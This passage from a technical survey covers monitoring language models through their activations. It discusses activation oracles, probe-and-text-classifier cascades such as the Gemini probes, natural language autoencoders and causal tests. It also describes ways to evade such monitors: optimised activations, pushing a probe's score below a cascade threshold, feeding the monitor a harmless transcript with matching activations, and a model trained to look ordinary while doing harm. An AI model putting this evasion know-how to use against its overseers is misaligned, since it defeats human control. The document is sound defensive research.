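An attacker can still choose the direction, so any attack on such an oracle enters at normal magnitude, like the optimised changes that the magnitude check missed. The operator can measure the original magnitude before the insertion step discards it, which takes almost no computation and would catch some crude tampering.

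Random changes of normal size may harm an oracle more than they harmed the coordinator, because the coordinator still had the corrupted specialist's evidence and the other specialists' caches. An oracle may receive only ten activations, and an attacker who replaces all of them removes everything the supervisor was meant to read.

Some oracles may not rescale at all. Bersia and Gaintseva describe adding the activation at its original length, though they say they follow the original recipe. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle that receives activations from every layer of the subject model at its own matching layers, and mentions no rescaling. This oracle reads up to 2,048 tokens from a 64-layer model, or about 131,000 activations, so in number of inputs it is closer to a cache reader than to an oracle that takes ten. Limits on magnitude would matter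 more if it doesn't rescale.

Authentication carries over best, because an HMAC works on any data. For an oracle, the manifest should also include each activation's layer and token position, because a genuine activation from the wrong place can also mislead it. Torrielli and colleagues found that one oracle named the secret word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through the subject model, but only 6% of the time from activations halfway through. An attacker who replaced the later activations with the halfway ones could make the oracle much less useful without altering any values.

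Repair is harder to transfer because HandoffGuard learned from the replies the target gave when it read the text itself, whereas an oracle is supposed to report things the text doesn't contain. An operator could instead train a guard to reproduce the oracle's answers on untampered activations, but the guard might learn to make unusual activations look ordinary and so remove the evidence the supervisor needs.

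Rejecting activations has a similar risk. If the supervisor discards a suspicious activation and lets the subject model's answer through, an attacker only has to make the activations look suspicious to evade supervision. The supervisor should therefore treat a failed check as an alarm.

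## Comparing activations with outputs and with the reader's own report

Authentication can show that activations arrived unaltered, but the supervisor may still misread them. To check a reading, the operator needs to compare it with other evidence, and the subject model's output is the easiest to get. If the supervisor writes a description, the operator can also try to rebuild the activation from it, or change the activation and see whether the subject model then behaves as the description implies.

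### When only one classifier raises an alarm

Suppose one classifier reads the subject model's activations and catches 90% of harmful requests, while another reads its answer and catches 80%. Suppose also that each flags 1% of harmless requests and that their errors are independent. The table applies these assumptions to the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

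| Activation reader | Text classifier | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 18 | 9,900 | 0.2% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 8 | 9,900 | 0.1% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 2 | 980,100 | 0.0002% |

Two alarms are much stronger evidence than one, but only if the classifiers make different mistakes. If half of each classifier's false alarms fall on the same requests, such as ordinary questions about computer security, about 5,000 harmless requests set off both. The share of double alarms that are real then drops from 42% to 1.4%.

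If the activations raise an alarm and the output does not, the subject model may represent something harmful that its answer leaves out. It may also have received a dangerous request and refused it, in which case both verdicts are correct.

An alarm from the text classifier but not the reader suggests that the reader has a blind spot, or that someone has shaped the activations to fool it. But counting these alarms wouldn't reveal an attack, for the same reason that watching the size of the review queue wouldn't. The operator would do better to review the cases that the text classifier scores very high and the reader scores very low.

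When neither classifier raises an alarm, the request is probably harmless, but only because most requests are. The share of attacks that get past both classifiers depends on how often they miss the same ones.

Even perfect classifiers, one reading activations and the other reading text, would sometimes disagree, because activations can hold information that the text omits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the document or written descriptions of its own activations on that document. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. It had apparently computed something about the writers that it didn't report when asked, although the model that wrote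 the descriptions may have made some of the inferences itself.

Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. So some disagreements come from a weak text classifier, and a better one would remove them.

Text can also contain information that the reader lacks. Most readers take activations from only a few layers and positions, and the subject model can use earlier tokens through the KV cache without the relevant information passing through any of those activations.

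Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, concludes that a monitor that reads both the activations and the text can beat a text-only monitor only on questions that the text doesn't settle. Denamganaï cites earlier work on deception probes in which adding the probe's score to a text monitor improved the monitor only slightly, and made it worse on the one dataset where the visible text settled the answer.

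### Google DeepMind's pairing of a probe with a text classifier

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a probe and a text classifier together at Google DeepMind. The task was to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The probe read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the text classifier was a language model with written instructions for spotting such prompts. Both assessed only the user's prompt, not the model's answer, so the study compares two ways of reading a request. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini.

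| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

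The two classifiers have different weaknesses, which is what an operator wants from a pair. But the table gives only separate error rates, so it doesn't show how many attacks got past both.

The result for long prompts depends heavily on the probe's design. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. The probe in the table averages its scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

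The researchers combined the classifiers in a *cascade*. If *s* is the probe's score, the verdict is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the text classifier's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The overall error is a weighted average of all the error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. A cascade that sent Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain had a lower error than either alone, and one version of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

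The cascade has the same weakness as *D²-Monitor*, because an attacker who can push the probe's score below *τ*₁ avoids the text classifier. Randomly checking prompts that the probe scored as clearly harmless would help here too.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't do much against adaptive attacks. Their probe missed 42.5% of the stories in a set they call "adaptive red teaming", even though nobody optimised the stories against the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them by rewriting each request once, and a more complicated method that learned from failed attempts was not significantly better.

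### How much weight an oracle's answer deserves

When an activation oracle gives an answer that the text doesn't support, the operator has to decide whether to believe it. That is easier if each answer comes with a *calibrated* confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to get a confidence score from an oracle in the secret-word game. They evaluated each by its AUC, which measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. The table gives the range across their four oracles.

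| Source of the confidence | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fixed list of twenty possible words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of choosing the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

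When the operator can list the possible answers, the oracle should score each of them. For every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers produced this way were right. Scoring works better than free-text answering partly because in free text, generic words such as "secret" or "password" compete with the right answer. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty listed words. When the researchers made the oracle choose from the list in those cases, it picked the right word a third to a half of the time.

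An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list and must rely on agreement between samples or on the answer's probability. Both measures are good enough to decide which answers to check first, but they are less reliable as estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. Still, five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the sampling.

The oracles all came from the same training recipe, and nobody attacked them, so these figures show how confidence relates to errors that occur without an attack. Agreement between samples would not protect against an optimised vector like those in *Dreaming Vectors*, because the oracle would read the same misleading vector for every sample.

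### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A *natural language autoencoder* scores each description without using the original text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at Anthropic to audit the company's own models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Its two parts both start as copies of the subject model.

1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it.
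2. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and computes its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this possible.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h-\hat{h}|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|h-\bar{h}|^2}$$

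Here *h̄* is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

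The descriptions helped researchers find faulty training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. These examples confirmed the explanation independently of the reconstruction score.

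The score can be high even when the description is almost entirely false. Denamganaï describes an experiment with two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was representing and reached an FVE of 0.70. The second started from deliberately false guesses and reached 0.68, yet a judge model found 99.3% of its claims implausible. Training on reconstruction had also lowered the first autoencoder's share of plausible claims, from 21% to 7.6%.

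One possible reason is that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the part of each description about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The subject model was also small and fairly old. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were judged plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than the falsely trained autoencoder's.

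Denamganaï's own experiment tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a true description from a false one. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor converted the original description and several alternatives into activations, and Denamganaï counted how often the original's activation was closer to the real one than an alternative's was. When the alternatives described other conversations, the original was closer in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent copies with one, two or four altered claims, the original was closer in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. With one altered claim the figure was 60%, and the uncertainty range included 50%.

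The geometry helps explain this. The reconstructed activation typically points about 22° away from the real one. Changing one word of the description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", turns the reconstruction by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. For small angles the total error is then roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06^\circ$$

The false claim therefore worsened the score by about 0.06°, much less than the average of 1.78° for a light rewording that kept every claim true.

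A weakness of this test is that it treats the original description as true. If an edit replaced one false claim with another, neither version was true, which would push the result towards 50%. The test also covered only one released autoencoder, and only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, got a similar result by changing one claim at a time and measuring how much the score dropped:

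$$\Delta(c) = \text{score}(z) - \text{score}(z \text{ with claim } c \text{ altered})$$

Here *z* is the description, and the score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Descriptions from a released autoencoder scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims affected the score noticeably. The true share is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic only 28% of the time when it was definitely in the activation. Many details may also have been missing from the activation, because probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic.

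Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is to be expected from the objective. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" to find the right activation. The claim about the model's decision, which matters most to an auditor, could then be false without making the reconstruction worse.

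A test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is slightly more encouraging. Removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score is at least somewhat sensitive to truth. But the trend was noisy, the test covered only claims about the text, and the share of invented claims didn't fall during training.

A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence for any single claim in a description. A low score might be a useful warning that an activation is unusual, and two of SafetyNet's detectors use failed reconstructions in a similar way. An attacker with access to gradients could optimize against the score, so it would need to be tested against such attacks before use.

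A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together may also develop a private code, in which false wording helps the reconstructor because both have learned what it stands for. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs on synthetic data by using a separately trained reconstructor. Denamganaï found little sign of one in the released autoencoder. Having an outside model reword the descriptions typically harmed reconstruction only 2% as much as substituting a description of another conversation. Scoring descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor is still a sensible precaution.

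### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 rounds. For another 50 rounds, a judge model rewarded claims that it could verify from the text and penalised claims that the text contradicted. This substantially raised the accuracy of checkable claims. When they used the reward throughout training, the autoencoder's descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

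The reward also made the autoencoder worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations by steering, perhaps because the judge treated anything absent from the text as a false claim. If so, the reward could make a supervisor worse at finding what the text leaves out, which is the main reason to read activations.

The improved autoencoder also takes in activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. It did better than the standard one on most tests, including some that test for information the model doesn't report. As training went on, its scores for revealing how the model had solved a maths problem rose early and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving.

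Dingeto instead trains the subject model to keep chosen information readable. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict this information from the activations, and their errors count towards the model's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w \, L_{\text{classifiers}}$$

In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small model with 160 million parameters, the chosen information was whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. Newly trained probes then detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary model. The model's language ability barely declined when 64 words were protected, but it declined noticeably with 512.

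A new verbaliser trained on this model was still correct for only 44% to 46% of the words it mentioned, though this was higher than the figure of about 6% on the ordinary model. But a probe could distinguish its true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96.

Dingeto then let an adversary insert false words into the descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The adversary removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

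This is a good result against an attacker who can tamper with a reader's report. It provides no evidence of protection against an attacker who can shape the activations, because that attacker could also change what the probe reads. Dingeto's threat model leaves out this second kind of attacker. The protection also covers only the chosen words, and it starts to fade within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place.

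Denamganaï proposes adding false descriptions to the autoencoder's training and rewarding it for making the true one easier to pick out. Nobody has reported results for this proposal yet. Until a remedy works on larger models, it is safest to treat a description as a suggestion and check each important claim with a probe or some other method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because those themes are more likely to be true. That helps with random errors, but an attacker who can shape several neighbouring activations may be able to create a false theme.

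### Changing the activation and watching the behaviour

A probe can confirm that information is in an activation without showing that the model uses it. A causal test checks whether the model uses the information by altering the activation in a way that should change what the model does if the description is right. In Dingeto's experiment, swapping the activations that held the chosen words barely changed the model's behaviour.

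Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to finish the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference *Δ* between the two results. They then added this difference to the real activation:

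$$h' = h + \alpha\,|h|\,\frac{\Delta}{|\Delta|}$$

*α* sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model no longer ended on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

This shows that the activation affects the rhyme, which a reconstruction score can't show. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a result doesn't prove every part of the description. In one case, changing a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalised" changed the model's choices. The activation might encode a belief about rewards, but it might instead encode the instructions or a simple leaning towards certain answers, and the same edit could shift any of these.

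The same problem affects descriptions that suggest a model has noticed it is being tested. More realistic prompts make such descriptions less common, but that would also happen if the activation only tracked how artificial the prompt looks. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to find a case where they predict different behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld give an example of a more specific prediction. Earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas. They suppressed it and put a feature for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", as expected if it used the state to find the capital.

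Causal tests are most useful to a supervisor for checking a surprising alarm. One such test helped expose the false "bird" reading in *Dreaming Vectors*. A tester should also try a random change of the same length and an edit that only rewords the description. If those change the behaviour just as much, the original result is weak evidence for the reading.

A failed causal test doesn't prove the description false. The model may hold the same information in other layers or at other tokens, or may use it only later in the conversation. These tests also require extra runs of the subject model, and an agent with access to real tools should be tested only in an isolated copy of its environment. The tests are therefore suitable for audits and for reviewing serious alarms, but too slow for most requests.

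Changing the text is often easier. When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, one suspected cause was the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

Bazzani and Mossing used the same approach to find which of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers came from a misleading hint, removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed. They tested whether the autoencoder's descriptions could distinguish those errors from ordinary ones, and none of their improvements to the autoencoder helped. They cite earlier work in which several activation readers were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If the operator suspects that part of the prompt caused an answer, removing that part and rerunning the model gives better evidence than a reader's explanation.

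### Re-encoding the text with a trusted copy

The operator can also give the visible text to a trusted copy of the subject model and compare the copy's activations with the subject's. How the operator should interpret a difference depends on the copy.

With an exact copy and exactly the same text, this is the recomputation check again, which can expose tampering but not a hidden plan.

An exact copy is more informative if the subject model received something the visible text leaves out, such as secret instructions or a cache from another model. The copy reads only the visible text, so its activations will differ from the subject's. An ordinary confidential system prompt would also cause a difference, so the operator would need to include every legitimate instruction in the copy's input.

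To find something that training put into the subject model, the operator needs a copy with other weights, for example from before the model's last round of fine-tuning. The two models' activations will then differ on every text, and the operator has to learn what a normal difference looks like. One way is to fit a matrix *A* and a constant vector *c* on harmless text, so that they predict the subject model's activations from the copy's. On new text *x*, the unexplained part is

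$$d(x) = h_{\text{subject}}(x) - \big(A\,h_{\text{copy}}(x) + c\big)$$

An unusually long *d* suggests that the subject model is representing something that the copy is not.

There is some evidence that a map like this can correct for ordinary changes in a model. Dingeto found that probes dropped to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that a map of this form, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases. But Dingeto used the map to repair probes, so the result doesn't show that the unexplained part would reveal hidden behaviour.

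The map could also hide what the operator is looking for. If a subject model represents its secret word in every conversation, *c* will absorb the word's contribution. Bersia and Gaintseva's retrained oracles may have failed for a similar reason. The comparison therefore suits behaviour that appears only occasionally, such as a backdoor, provided the text used for fitting doesn't trigger it.

False alarms are also likely. Like Soopal and colleagues' probe, *d* could detect harmless fine-tuning if the operator fitted the map before a harmless update, so a test needs the same harmless-adapter control. The test could also use a same-text control that Denamganaï suggests, in which researchers steer the subject model but keep the transcript unchanged.

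Even a clear difference has to be interpreted. Torrielli and colleagues mention the activation difference lens, an existing method for describing how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. An operator could use something similar to investigate a long *d*, but would need to check the resulting description like any other.

### When an attacker controls both the text and the activations

Comparing two sources helps only if the attacker can't make them agree. An attacker who can only send prompts influences both the text and the activations but can't set them separately, so they have to find a prompt that gets past the classifiers on both and still produces the harmful behaviour.

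An attacker who controls the machine running the subject model could send the supervisor a harmless conversation and the real activations for that conversation while the model does something else. Neither classifier would flag anything, the description would be as accurate as usual, and an exact copy of the model would reproduce the activations. Even an HMAC would be valid, because the machine has the key. These checks would show that the text and activations match each other, but not that they record what the model actually did.

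The operator can make this harder by collecting the text where it takes effect, for example from the message that reaches the user or the command that reaches a tool. A trusted machine can then run the model on that text to compute the activations. This check no longer relies on anything the attacker reports, but it needs the complete input. To limit the extra computation, the operator could check only a random sample of cases, along with any action that would be hard to undo.

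If the attacker also trained the subject model, computing the activations on a trusted machine isn't enough, because the model may have learned to produce ordinary-looking activations while it does harm. Comparing the model with a copy from before the attacker's training might still reveal a difference. This comparison would help least when the harmful output also looks ordinary, as a subtle flaw in a long piece of code would, and the model's activations are close to those for an honest mistake.
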